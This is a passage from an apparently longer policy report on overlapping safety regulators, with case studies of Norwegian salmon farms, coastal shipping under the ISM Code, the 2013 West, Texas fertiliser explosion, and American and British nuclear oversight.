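Norwegian companies raise most of their salmon in net cages along the coast, where crews work with boats, cranes and ropes in rough weather. Several authorities oversee each farm, and they mostly protect different things, such as the farmed fish, wild salmon and the workers. English hospitals, by contrast, often have to give several bodies the same information about the same risk. When a fish farm crew can't protect everything at once, unequal rules and sanctions may influence what it puts first.

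Fishing is the only occupation in Norway more dangerous than fish farming, according to *Safety climate and compliance in the Norwegian aquaculture industry* (Kongsvik, Thorvaldsen and colleagues, 2018). *Occupational Safety and Health in New Salmon Farming Concepts* (Størkersen, Salomonsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 7,200 people worked at roughly 1,000 farm sites in 2023. The labour inspectorate registered three or four injuries a year per 1,000 aquaculture employees from 2015 to 2022, and ten people died between 2012 and 2022.

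### Five authorities and their powers

Thorvaldsen, Størkersen and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Management in Norwegian Fish Farming*, count five authorities with separate responsibilities. The Food Safety Authority oversees fish health and welfare, including control of salmon lice, which also threaten wild salmon. The Directorate of Fisheries deals with escaped fish. The Labour Inspection Authority protects workers, and the Maritime Authority oversees vessels and their crews. The fifth is probably the county governors, who inspect farms for pollution.

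The *Internal Control Regulations* from Arbeidstilsynet, the Labour Inspection Authority, require companies to manage their own risks systematically, but leave supervision to whichever authority enforces each safety or environmental law. Several authorities can therefore audit different parts of what is formally one system.

The regulators have different powers over a company. A farm needs permits from the Food Safety Authority and the county governor. Stortinget's *Innst. 76 S*, a parliamentary committee report, notes that the authorities can penalise breaches of the rules on fish health and welfare. The Maritime Authority certifies ships' safety management systems. Thorvaldsen and colleagues describe the Labour Inspection Authority's role in safety management as simply making sure that a company has documented a system.

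Lice also affect whether a company may expand. The "traffic light" system, which the government introduced in 2017, bases permission to increase production on average lice levels in each of 13 coastal regions. Juliana Figueira Haugen interviewed 23 people from industry, government, environmental groups and elsewhere for a paper called *Plague or cholera?*, according to *New research questions effectiveness of Norway's traffic light system*, on the trade news site SalmonBusiness. In an article from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, she said the system's biggest problem was that it considered only lice. Many of her interviewees wanted it to include escapes, fish deaths, nutrient discharges and disease, but worker injuries were not on her list.

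Worker safety was missing from innovation policy too. In 2015 the government began offering special permits for new kinds of farm that might solve problems with lice, escapes and lack of space. Worker safety was not a criterion for these permits, according to Størkersen and colleagues' 2025 study. The government required reports from the projects so that other companies could learn from them, but the reports don't describe working conditions.

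All this suggests that companies have more to gain from controlling lice than from preventing injuries. But the comparison is incomplete, because Thorvaldsen and colleagues did not examine how often or how heavily each authority punishes farms.

### When the fish come first

Thorvaldsen and colleagues interviewed 35 people at seven companies in 2017, including 27 who worked at the farms and eight managers or safety staff onshore. The conflict between protecting fish and protecting workers falls heavily on the operational manager, who is responsible for both. According to Kongsvik and colleagues, a typical farm has three to six workers, and each operational manager runs one or two farms.

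Researchers have described this conflict since at least 2012, when Størkersen published *Fish first*, an article on how Norwegian farm crews make decisions. The 2025 study cites it as one of several studies that found workers sometimes put production and fish welfare ahead of their own safety.

Long hours are the clearest example. Two fish farmers told Thorvaldsen and colleagues about a shift of more than 30 hours, with no more than three hours of sleep. They had a right to eight or nine hours of rest but said managers' poor planning and time pressure often deprived them of it. Earlier research had found employees working up to 20 hours without sleep during large operations such as delousing. Another farmer said a tired worker might hit someone with the crane. Rest resembles the unmeasured task in the multitask model. Companies report lice levels to the authorities, who can compare them across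 the coast, but an inspector would find it much harder to check who slept on a particular night.

Regulation is only one possible reason for these priorities. Salmon are the company's product, so managers would want to keep them alive and inside the net even if no authority required it. People who look after animals every day may also care about them. *Minding the Gaps in Fish Welfare* describes how everyone who works directly with the fish must take regular courses in fish welfare.

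Delousing helps to separate the effect of regulation from that of commercial interest, because it is done partly to protect wild salmon, which the company doesn't sell. Størkersen, Osmundsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fish protection during fish production*, report that most farmed salmon deaths occur during operations partly related to protecting wild salmon from lice. If companies carry out exhausting operations that also kill their own fish, the lice rules probably account for some of the pressure on crews. But lice also harm farmed fish, which gives companies a commercial reason to remove them, so the rules can't account for all of the pressure.

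Some of the new farms can create a more direct conflict between preventing escapes and protecting workers. At farms whose cages sit below the surface, divers do some of the maintenance inside a closed net, because an opening could let fish escape. Divers can become entangled in the equipment there. But rules aimed at one danger can also reduce another. Most of the new designs should need much less delousing, which is one of the workers' riskier jobs.

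Worker-safety rules had mixed results. Most of the farm workers Thorvaldsen and colleagues interviewed thought new requirements, such as carrying a radio, a flotation device and a knife, had improved safety. One explained that a worker whose foot was caught in a rope could cut the rope with the knife. Some companies had also hired specialist vessels for delousing and maintaining moorings because of risk assessments. This protected the farms' own staff but moved some of the danger to contractors.

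Other risk assessments were mainly compliance work. A safety manager said his company had done them "to please the authorities" and to have an alibi, and was only now trying to make them useful. The assessments often still fell short of the requirements. Holmen, Utne and Haugen (2018) found several gaps between practice and the national standard, and found that companies involved workers too little to satisfy the regulations (*Risk assessments in the Norwegian aquaculture industry*).

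One manager complained about "demands, demands, demands" from four authorities. But an additional overseer seems to have helped workers at one company. Some of its customers required certification by the Aquaculture Stewardship Council, a private scheme concerned mainly with the environment. A safety manager there said that certifying four or five farms had brought demands for worker safety far beyond the company's previous practice, and that the company now had a separate quality department and a safety manager in each of its two regions. This is one person's account, and new posts don't guarantee fewer injuries, but it suggests that an additional overseer can draw attention to a neglected hazard when its approval affects sales.

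### Coordination since 2024

Norwegian authorities have worked together more in recent years, but mostly on matters other than the daily work of farm crews. The closest example of a joint approach to worker safety is *Arbeidsmiljø og sikkerhet i havbruk* (2024), a guide by the trade union Fellesforbundet and the industry association Sjømat Norge. The Labour Inspection Authority and the Maritime Authority contributed, and all four agreed on which workplace problems mattered most. Agreed advice could spare a company from reconciling two versions, although it doesn't merge any inspections.

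Several inspection campaigns had narrower aims. A 2024 campaign coordinated inspectors across the country, but they checked only environmental rules. County governors inspected 77 land-based fish farms and found breaches at 88% of them, according to *Landbasert akvakultur* (Monsen and Flatlandsmo, 2025). The Environment Agency planned to use the results when drafting standard environmental requirements, according to *Nine in ten land-based fish farms in breach of environmental rules* (SalmonBusiness).

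In 2024 and 2025 the Food Safety Authority (Mattilsynet) audited how companies managed risks to fish, beginning with the largest salmon producers (*Systemrevisjon av oppdrettsaktører 2024-2025*). Six agencies, including the Food Safety Authority, the Labour Inspection Authority and the Directorate of Fisheries, carried out joint checks on the seafood trade. According to SalmonBusiness' *Food Safety Authority* report, they inspected 85 fish transports and more than 60 consignments, which is very different from inspecting crews' work on net cages. There appears to be no published evaluation of whether joint visits to sea farms reduce repeated audits or change which hazards crews attend to.

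Proposals for wider coordination have tended to leave workers out. NTNU Samfunnsforskning, a research institute, recommended regional networks of the public bodies that manage fish farming. It said these should include at least the Food Safety Authority, the Directorate of Fisheries, the counties and the county governors' environmental departments, but listed neither of the authorities responsible for workers. In 2025 a parliamentary committee proposed that the government consider having one directorate coordinate the management of fish farming, with power to approve sites. In *Næringskomiteens forslag til vedtak med kommentarer*, the law firm SANDS doubted that this would simplify much if farms still needed the permits that take the longest, those from the Food Safety Authority and the county governors.

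The authorities may be able to avoid repeating the problem at farms planned for the open sea. In November 2024 the government consulted on technical rules for these farms and on which working-environment rules should protect their staff (*Forslag til regelverk for utforming og utrustning av akvakulturanlegg til havs*, 2024). The Directorate of Fisheries (Fiskeridirektoratet, 2025) replied that companies already found the fragmented technical rules for coastal farms difficult, and warned that fragmented rules offshore could lead to uneven levels of safety and to conflicting and overlapping requirements.

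### One safety code on coastal ships

The ships that carry live salmon are part of an industry with a different regulatory problem. Størkersen (2018), in *Bureaucracy overload calling for audit implosion*, studied these ships along with cargo vessels and fast passenger boats on the Norwegian coast. She and her co-workers did fieldwork and interviewed 83 people, including regulators, company managers and seafarers, to find out how the International Safety Management (ISM) Code affected their decisions.

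The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, began work on safety management after disasters such as the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, in which managers' errors played an important part. It adopted the code in 1993. The code requires each company to set a safety policy, write procedures for operating its ships and define how ship and shore communicate. It leaves the details to the company, which its supporters hoped would replace unthinking obedience to outside rules with a habit of thinking about safety.

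The way regulators audit the code works against that hope. They must check that a company has a system and that its crews follow it, but they do not judge the system's quality. A company therefore has good reason to choose one that is easy to audit. Størkersen found that companies bought standardised systems more complicated than their coastal ships needed. Navigators, who had to put these systems into practice for everyone else on board, ended up with much of the paperwork.

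The code has been mandatory in Norwegian coastal transport since 1998. Since about 2000, personal injuries have fallen while ship accidents have risen. *One size fits all?* (Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik, 2017) examined this contrast on passenger vessels, which had 2,704 reported injuries and 938 ship accidents between 2000 and 2014. Each injury kept someone off work for at least 72 hours, often after a fall or an accident while loading or mooring. The ship accidents were mostly groundings, fires and collisions with quays or bridges. The researchers interviewed 19 officials from two maritime agencies and 28 people from companies that ran fast passenger boats.

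They suggest that the same code affected the two kinds of accident differently. Emergency drills, protective equipment and a short risk discussion before a job made sense to crews and fitted the way they already worked. These routines could plausibly prevent crushed fingers and falls. The company's procedures required navigators on the bridge to concentrate entirely on sailing, but they also had to fill in logs, answer managers' emails, take customers' calls and find replacements for sick colleagues. Many did this while sailing because doing it at other times would have cut into their sleep.

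In the multitask model, this means k may have different signs in different parts of the same ship. On deck, compliance work can make improvement easier, but on the bridge the two compete for one person's attention. A captain asked, "We've got the papers in order, but is it really better?"

Formal requirements also influenced which hazards companies noticed. One regulator remembered fishermen who fell into the sea and couldn't climb back on board. He asked why they didn't install ladders, and the answer was that no rule required them.

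### Other explanations for the accident figures

Competitive tendering may matter as much as the code. Norwegian counties hire private companies to run passenger routes and generally have to choose the cheapest of otherwise equal bids. Managers said they could not win a contract if they planned to spend more on safety than the law required. Small crews and tight timetables would leave a navigator with too much to do even without the code's paperwork.

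Størkersen and colleagues also mention automation and changes in reporting. Automation alone might produce both trends if it kept sailors away from dangerous equipment but made navigators less attentive. Better reporting of minor collisions would make ship accidents appear to rise even if they had not become more common. The researchers thought the trends diverged too much for such factors to explain the whole difference, but they did not test this statistically.

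Their interviews can't settle the matter either. They did not ask interviewees to compare the two types of accident, but made the comparison themselves afterwards. The trends they discuss also begin after the code took effect, so there is no earlier period to compare them with. Coastal fishers might provide a comparison, since they came under safety management rules almost twenty years later than seafarers. *Traps and tricks of safety management at sea* (Størkersen and Thorvaldsen, 2021) compares what the two groups said about the rules. The fishers emphasised practical skills, while the seafarers complained of extensive documentation and procedures that didn't fit their work. Comparing the groups' accident rates over time would be a better test, although fishing boats and ferries face different dangers.

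Most of this evidence concerns one code that one authority audits. It suggests that compliance work can take attention away from danger even when regulators don't overlap, so having fewer regulators would not necessarily help the navigator. The fish farms provide better evidence about the effects of several authorities with different priorities, but nobody has compared similar farms under different sanctions.

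The counties make the shipping case more like that of the fish farms. They are customers, not safety regulators, but most of them fine a company each time a vessel misses its timetable. The fine is certain and immediate, whereas a captain who hurries will usually arrive safely. Crew members said the fines made them think about money before safety. Størkersen and colleagues recommended stronger safety criteria in the tenders, so that a company could pay for safer operation without losing the route to a cheaper bidder.

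## The West, Texas fertiliser explosion: several regulators and an uncovered hazard

Norwegian fish farm crews knew that cranes and long shifts were dangerous, even when the fish took priority. Several agencies enforced rules at a small fertiliser business in Texas, but none appears to have examined the risk of the explosion that destroyed it in 2013.

The West Fertilizer Company blended fertiliser and sold it to farmers in West, a town of about 2,800 people south of Dallas. On the evening of 17 April 2013, its fertiliser building caught fire. About 20 minutes after the first emergency call, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and damaged more than 150 buildings outside the site, including three schools and a nursing home. Hospitals treated more than 260 people.

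The main account of the disaster is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). The Board, a federal body, investigates chemical accidents but has no enforcement powers, as The Texas Tribune's *Texas Hasn't Done Enough* (2016) points out. Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, can detonate when a fire heats and contaminates it. The company kept it in plywood bins inside a wooden building without sprinklers, next to a room full of seeds and twine. The Board concluded that the bins probably helped the fire spread and contaminated the fertiliser, which made it easier to detonate.

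### The agencies and what they checked

At least seven federal and state agencies had some responsibility for the plant.

| Agency | What it regulated | Last known inspection | What it found | Did its rules cover an explosion of stored ammonium nitrate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Workers' safety | 1985 | Three violations; $30 penalty | Yes, through an old storage rule |
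| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Chemical releases that could harm the public | 2006 | Late and deficient risk plan; $2,300 fine | Only through a general duty that it did not use |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Security of chemicals | None | Nothing; it did not know about the ammonium nitrate | Only as a security risk |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | Transport | Date unclear; fine in 2012 | Mislabelled tanks, no security plan; $5,250 paid | No |
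| Texas Commission on Environmental Quality | Air permits | 2007 | No permit for ammonia (2006) | No |
| Office of the Texas State Chemist | Fertiliser labels and sales | April 2013 | Inaccurate fertiliser mixtures | No |
| Texas Department of State Health Services | Chemical inventories | None known | Ammonium nitrate first reported in the 2012 inventory | Reporting only |

The State Chemist's inspectors visited the plant most often. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texplainer* (2013), they came four times in 2011 and four times in 2012 to check labelling, and returned on 5 April 2013, twelve days before the explosion. CBS News' *West Fertilizer Co. Under Scrutiny* reported that the violations they noted usually concerned inaccurate mixtures. Such checks protect farmers who have paid for a certain amount of nitrogen, but they did not address whether the bins could burn.

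Texas also had security rules for selling ammonium nitrate, which can be used in bombs. Workers at the plant knew to check that buyers were registered and wanted it for farming. But the Board found that some workers didn't know the chemical could explode, and many of the others knew only because of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

The owners, who took over in 2004, generally corrected problems that inspectors pointed out. KERA's *EPA Fined West Fertilizer Plant In 2006* (2013) lists the faults EPA found in the company's risk plan, such as operating procedures that didn't cover what would happen if they weren't followed. The company then hired an insurer to write a fuller plan for its ammonia, a toxic gas that it stored under pressure. After the state environmental commission cited the company for lacking an ammonia permit, the company set up maintenance and inspection programmes to prevent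 leaks. The Sentinel-Tribune reported that the transport regulator first set its fine at $10,000, and that the company paid a smaller fine after reporting that it had fixed the problems.

This compliance work probably made an ammonia leak less likely, so it was also improvement work. But the company ended up with a detailed plan for ammonia and nothing comparable for ammonium nitrate.

### Two federal rules and their lists

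After a series of chemical disasters, Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 and told both OSHA and EPA to write rules on preventing accidents. OSHA's Process Safety Management standard, which took effect in 1992, protects employees from catastrophic releases of toxic, reactive, flammable or explosive chemicals. Its 14 elements include analysing what could go wrong in a process, writing operating procedures, training workers, maintaining equipment and investigating incidents.

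EPA issued its Risk Management Program rule in 1996 to prevent toxic or flammable releases and limit their harm to people and the environment outside the plant. A covered plant must estimate its worst possible release, list its accidents from the past five years and prepare for emergencies. Most covered plants must also run a prevention programme. Each plant files a plan with EPA and updates it at least every five years.

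The two rules overlap by design. EPA sorts processes into three levels by risk, and the top level requires a prevention programme almost identical to OSHA's. A refinery covered by both rules can therefore use much of the same work to comply with each. But both rules apply mainly to plants that hold more than a set amount of a listed chemical.

Ammonia was on both OSHA's and EPA's lists with a threshold of 10,000 pounds, and the plant had 34,000. But OSHA's standard didn't apply, because it exempted retailers. At the time, OSHA counted a business as a retailer if more than half of its income came from selling directly to end users, and the company sold mainly to farmers. EPA placed the plant in its middle level, which required a hazard review only for the ammonia. The company's 2011 plan listed toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards, but not fire or explosion.

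Ammonium nitrate was on neither list. OSHA had selected reactive chemicals from those rated 3 or 4, the two highest reactivity ratings in a system from the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model fire codes. Ammonium nitrate was rated 3, but OSHA left it out. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s and shelved the idea in 2001, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *West Preliminary Findings*. OSHA blamed limited resources and other priorities. Even if OSHA had added it, the company in West would still have been exempt as a retailer.

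EPA considered reactive substances, including ammonium nitrate, when it drew up its list in the early 1990s. It put off a decision because it lacked an adequate technical basis for estimating their effects on people outside a plant. In 2002 the Board recommended that both agencies extend their rules to reactive hazards, but neither had done so by 2013.

### An old rule that did apply

OSHA had a rule for this hazard. Since 1971, its standard on explosives and blasting agents had included a section on storing ammonium nitrate, which applied to any site with more than 1,000 pounds. The West site held between 80,000 and 120,000 pounds. The rule prohibited untreated wooden bins and required either a separate building or a fire-resistant wall between the fertiliser and anything combustible. The company's bins and seed room violated these requirements. After the explosion, OSHA issued 24 citations,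 nine of them for serious violations of this section, and the company settled without admitting guilt.

Few people in the fertiliser trade seem to have known about the rule, whose title suggests that it concerns only makers of explosives. In 1997 the Fertilizer Institute, a major trade association, told EPA that the rule didn't apply to sites that stored ammonium nitrate unless they also handled explosives. The Board says this was wrong. Safety consultants who visited West after 2004 never mentioned the rule in their final reports.

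OSHA also rarely enforced the storage rule. It last inspected the plant in 1985, when it issued citations about ammonia, respirators and record-keeping. The penalty was $30, according to OSHA's *Inspection Detail*. The Board found 19 inspections nationwide before the explosion that had led to citations under the storage rule. Nine were at farm-related businesses, eight of them in the 1970s. The ninth was in Florida in 1997, after an employee complained, according to PBS's *Investigation reveals little oversight of U.S. chemical plants*.

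The Clean Air Act also gives owners a general duty to manage extremely hazardous substances safely, whether or not EPA has listed them. The Board thought EPA could probably have cited West under this duty, but EPA did not, even after the explosion.

Obeying the storage rule might not have prevented the disaster. The rule allowed wooden bins with a protective coating, although coated wood still burns, and required sprinklers only for more than 2,500 tons of bagged ammonium nitrate. But an inspector enforcing it in 2012 would at least have objected to the seed room, and the Board found no evidence that ammonium nitrate had ever detonated at an American site that complied with the rule.

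### Did overlap cause the gap?

Overlap would be to blame if agencies had neglected ammonium nitrate because they relied on one another. The explosives industry did once use overlap as an argument to shorten EPA's list, but that doesn't explain the absence of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, which was never among the explosives removed. When EPA listed high explosives in 1994, the Institute of Makers of Explosives challenged the listing in court, arguing in part that four other agencies already controlled them. EPA had earlier replied to such arguments that existing rules did not consistently require plants to assess hazards and limit the consequences of accidents. It nevertheless settled the case and removed the explosives in 1998 in return for the industry's promise to improve local emergency response.

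OSHA's choice of inspection sites is better evidence. ProPublica's *What Went Wrong in West, Texas* reported that since 2011 OSHA had based inspections partly on the risks that plants reported to EPA. The West plant had reported no risk of fire or explosion, so it wasn't a priority. Using EPA's information saved OSHA from asking for it again. But EPA's rule didn't require plants to assess ammonium nitrate, so the chemical's omission from EPA's list also affected which plants OSHA inspected.

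DHS required companies to report ammonium nitrate for security purposes, but OSHA and EPA required no such reports. By August 2013 at least 1,300 sites had reported it to DHS, according to GAO's *Chemical Safety*. Sharing this information could have helped OSHA find other sites, but not West, because the company there had never reported to DHS. The state health department did have the company's figure for ammonium nitrate, from its 2012 inventory. As at Mid Staffordshire, some of the information had reached a body that was not expected to act on it.

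Local authorities left further gaps. The county's emergency plan omitted the plant because officials wrongly thought that its fertilisers were exempt from the planning requirements. Texas had no statewide fire code, and neither the county nor the city had adopted one. The city limits ran through the site, so a county code would have covered only the fertiliser warehouse and a city code only the rest of the site.

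Incomplete lists and rare inspections explain more of the failure than overlap does. OSHA attributed its failure to list ammonium nitrate to resources and priorities, and EPA to a lack of technical knowledge. Neither said that the other was handling the hazard, the explanation that Sagan's argument about overseers relaxing would suggest. A single agency with OSHA's storage rule that didn't visit for 28 years would have missed the bins too. Overlap probably made things somewhat worse through the borrowed risk reports, and repeated corrections on ammonia may have led the owners to think their plant was safe.

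### Coordination after the explosion

In August 2013 President Obama issued Executive Order 13650, which told federal agencies to coordinate better with state and local partners, share information and modernise their rules. *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* (2014), by the Federal Working Group on Executive Order 13650, sets out these aims. DHS, EPA and the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, led the work.

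The agencies soon published joint advice on storing ammonium nitrate. In 2014, 1,340 people attended 32 EPA workshops for local emergency planners in Texas and four neighbouring states. In December 2014 OSHA gave its inspectors guidance on the old storage rule and a list of industries likely to hold the substance. The Board thought the guidance made the rule clearer but noted that it provided no money for more inspections, and recommended a regional inspection campaign.

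Texas relied on the State Chemist, an agency that already visited these sites. Under rules revised in June 2014, it must inspect ammonium nitrate stores and check that combustible materials are at least 30 feet away. A business that fails can lose its licence to sell the fertiliser. To get that licence each year, a business must also have filed its security report with DHS and its chemical inventory with the state. The State Chemist's licence thus gives companies a reason to meet two other agencies' reporting requirements. A 2015 state law added inspections by the State Fire Marshal and a ten-day deadline for correcting hazards.

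There is much less evidence about what changed inside plants. PBS reported that an OSHA official told GAO in 2014 that the agency had "already made significant improvements" to reduce the likelihood of accidents, but guidance and letters don't show how many companies replaced their wooden bins. In January 2017 the Board's web page, *West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire*, still listed all 19 of its recommendations as open. Explosions are also too rare for counting them to settle the question quickly. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* suggests that regulators of high-hazard industries track near misses and other warning signs instead. For ammonium nitrate, the State Chemist's inspection results could serve this purpose if they recorded how each site stored it.

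Both federal agencies have since tried to tighten their rules, with delays and reversals. In July 2015 OSHA tried to narrow the retail exemption. The fertiliser industry said this would bring more than 3,800 sites under Process Safety Management because of their ammonia. Five months later OSHA postponed enforcement until after September 2016. EPA issued a stricter Risk Management Program rule in 2017, but many of its provisions never took effect, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). EPA withdrew or changed many of them in 2019, then restored and expanded many in 2024.

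In February 2026 EPA proposed to change the rule again (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). The proposal's stated aims include avoiding duplicate requirements and bringing the rule closer to OSHA's standard, according to AIHA's *EPA Proposes to Amend Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final version later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*). Closer alignment could spare a refinery from meeting two versions of the same duty. It would have made little difference at West, which was exempt from OSHA's standard and subject to EPA's rule only for its ammonia.

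## Nuclear power: an industry body beside the regulator, and Britain's dispute over duplication

At West, several agencies inspected the plant, but none appears to have examined the danger that destroyed it. American nuclear power stations, by contrast, have two overseers that both watch how safely people run the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a federal agency that makes and enforces rules. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) belongs to the companies that run the plants and has no legal powers. Britain divides the work among several public bodies, and a 2025 government review concluded that they duplicated one another's work and made nuclear projects slower and more expensive.

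### An overseer that the operators own

INPO dates from 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve there stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made a similar mistake. Davis-Besse was running at low power and escaped damage, but nobody made sure that the crew at Three Mile Island learned about the incident. The companies set up INPO partly to pass on such lessons.

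INPO's members elect its board, which consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies at the time of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reported that INPO had 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry. A maintenance manager on loan from another plant knows which shortcuts people take.

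About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. Its members watch control-room shifts, maintenance jobs and training sessions, and compare them with the best practice they know from elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant, with 1 as the best grade. It doesn't publish the grades, but it shows the industry's chief executives how one another's plants have done, so an executive whose plant is near the bottom has to face peers who know it.

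A bad grade can also cost a company money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the operators' mutual insurer, considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums. A company with a poor grade can't easily switch to an insurer that ignores INPO, since NEIL underwrites essentially all the property insurance of American nuclear utilities, according to the rating agency AM Best (Captive International, *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024).

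The NRC checks whether a plant meets the legal minimum, and can fine the operator or shut the reactor if it doesn't. INPO aims for excellence, so its visitors can criticise a plant that has broken no rule. They might object to a pump that works but fails more often than the same pump elsewhere, long before the problem becomes a violation. INPO's grade gives the company a reason to fix the pump, which raises the value of improvement work. The visitors' findings may also show engineers where to look, as in the multitask model's case where compliance makes improvement easier.

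### How much of the improvement is due to INPO

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against all of them. This gave every company an interest in how its competitors ran their reactors, and Rees argued that INPO had turned that interest into effective peer pressure.

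He also showed how much the pressure depended on the NRC. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management in a letter to its board, and the company's top executives left. INPO may have understood the problem better than the NRC did, but the company could ignore INPO until the NRC acted.

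Around 1980, American reactors generated less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. Since the early 2000s the figure has been about 90%. Output isn't a measure of safety, but a plant that keeps breaking down is usually badly run. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer over the same period.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every American operator joined, leaving no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC tightened its own requirements for training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and some poor performers closed, which raised the average. In 2012 the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the deregulation of electricity markets and the consolidation of ownership that followed had also raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%. INPO oversaw all the reactors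 they compared, so it can't explain that part of the improvement.

Operators probably tell INPO more because it keeps their answers confidential, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether plants with good grades have fewer dangerous events. Outsiders also rarely hear about problems that INPO found in time, while its failures can become public.

### What both overseers missed at Davis-Besse

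The best-known failure came at Davis-Besse, the plant with the earlier stuck valve. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel found that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel around it. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the hot, high-pressure water inside.

Earlier warnings included acid deposits on the vessel head and rust particles that had been clogging filters in the building for more than two years. In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of vulnerable reactors to check their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next planned shutdown, and the NRC let it keep the reactor running until mid-February. INPO's teams had also visited the plant while the hole was growing and had not uncovered it.

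This counts against the simple argument for redundancy, that a second inspector catches much of what the first misses. Nobody can examine the vessel head while the reactor is running, so both overseers depended heavily on what the company told them about its own inspections. FirstEnergy later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had misled the NRC about those inspections. A second overseer adds little if it relies on the same false account, however different its standards are.

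The NRC knew about the danger of cracked nozzles and made its own decision to allow more time, so Davis-Besse doesn't show that each overseer relaxed because it trusted the other. One failure also can't show that INPO adds nothing, since judging that would mean weighing that failure against everything INPO has caught.

### Several regulators for one British site

British ministers worried about the opposite problem, too much checking. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in February 2025, led by John Fingleton, an economist who had run the Office of Fair Trading. Its aim was to make civil and defence nuclear projects faster and cheaper without making them less safe. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and accepted that the industry had an excellent safety record. He argued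 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation was central to this.

These are the main bodies that a project in England may have to satisfy:

| Body | What it oversees | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Nuclear safety, security and transport | Licenses sites; can order a shutdown or prosecute |
| Environment Agency | Pollution, radioactive waste and cooling water | Grants and enforces permits |
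| Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator | The Ministry of Defence's nuclear programmes | Authorises activities under ministry policy; no direct legal powers |
| Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | Ordinary workplace dangers | Inspects workplaces and enforces the law |
| Natural England | Wildlife and protected habitats | Gives advice that decision-makers must weigh heavily |
| Secretary of state, through the Planning Inspectorate | Whether a large project may go ahead | Grants or refuses consent |

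As many as six regulators can oversee a single defence project, and none of them leads. Some sites answer for the same equipment to both ONR and the defence regulator, whose conditions largely copy ONR's. ONR and the Environment Agency also both deal with radiation, where ONR expects risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" and the Environment Agency expects discharges to be "as low as reasonably achievable". ONR considers the two principles broadly equivalent, but an operator still has to satisfy both authorities.

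Fingleton also claims that regulators' expectations about the same risk sometimes become mutually exclusive. That would be conflict in the strict sense, which GAO could not find in 1981. He gives no example alongside the claim, and he has better evidence for duplication.

At Winfrith in Dorset, Nuclear Restoration Services (NRS) had to strip asbestos from an old reactor before it could dismantle the core. High radiation made this difficult, so NRS planned the job with a licensed asbestos contractor, ONR and asbestos experts from HSE. After four years of progress, a change of regulators led to the withdrawal of the approved work plan. NRS had to get its own asbestos licence, although the contractor already held one. The second licence led to duplicate records but didn't change how workers removed the asbestos. The 12-month delay cost about £4 million in staff and contractors, and postponing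 the next phase cost another £4.5 million.

If the account is right, the second licence did not improve safety, and the delay postponed the dismantling of an old reactor. But Fingleton doesn't explain why the plan lost its approval, and he gives no references for the evidence behind his case studies, partly so that people would speak openly, so readers can't check whether the regulator had found something wrong. The problem also seems to have arisen when one regulator took over from another. A rule that a new regulator must normally honour its predecessor's approvals might have prevented it without changing the number of regulators.

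Public authorities duplicated assessment work on the planned Sizewell C power station in Suffolk for a different reason. When Britain copied European habitat law into its own, it required every public authority that authorises part of a project to check the effect on protected sites. The business secretary made one assessment before granting planning consent, and the Environment Agency made others before granting its permits. The assessments covered many of the same sites, used the same studies and applied the same tests. Fingleton recommended that the first assessment should normally count for later approvals, which would be a form of equivalence.

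### Expensive caution without overlap

Fingleton's most expensive nuclear example isn't mainly about overlap. Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, will have three systems, costing £700 million, to protect fish from its cooling-water intakes. Modelling by its developer, EDF, suggests that they will save 0.083 salmon a year (about one every 12 years), along with 18 allis shad, six river lampreys and up to 528 twaite shad. EDF has an interest in a low estimate because it pays for the equipment. The cost is about 80 times the loss at Winfrith. Appointing a lead regulator wouldn't reduce it unless that regulator could also require less protection.

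Fingleton blames such spending on incentives. Regulators suffer when something goes wrong and get little reward when a project succeeds. Operators often find it easier to add another safeguard than to argue that they don't need it, and many have no competitors to push them to keep costs down. One company told the taskforce that it had avoided modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said that nobody had asked it about the method.

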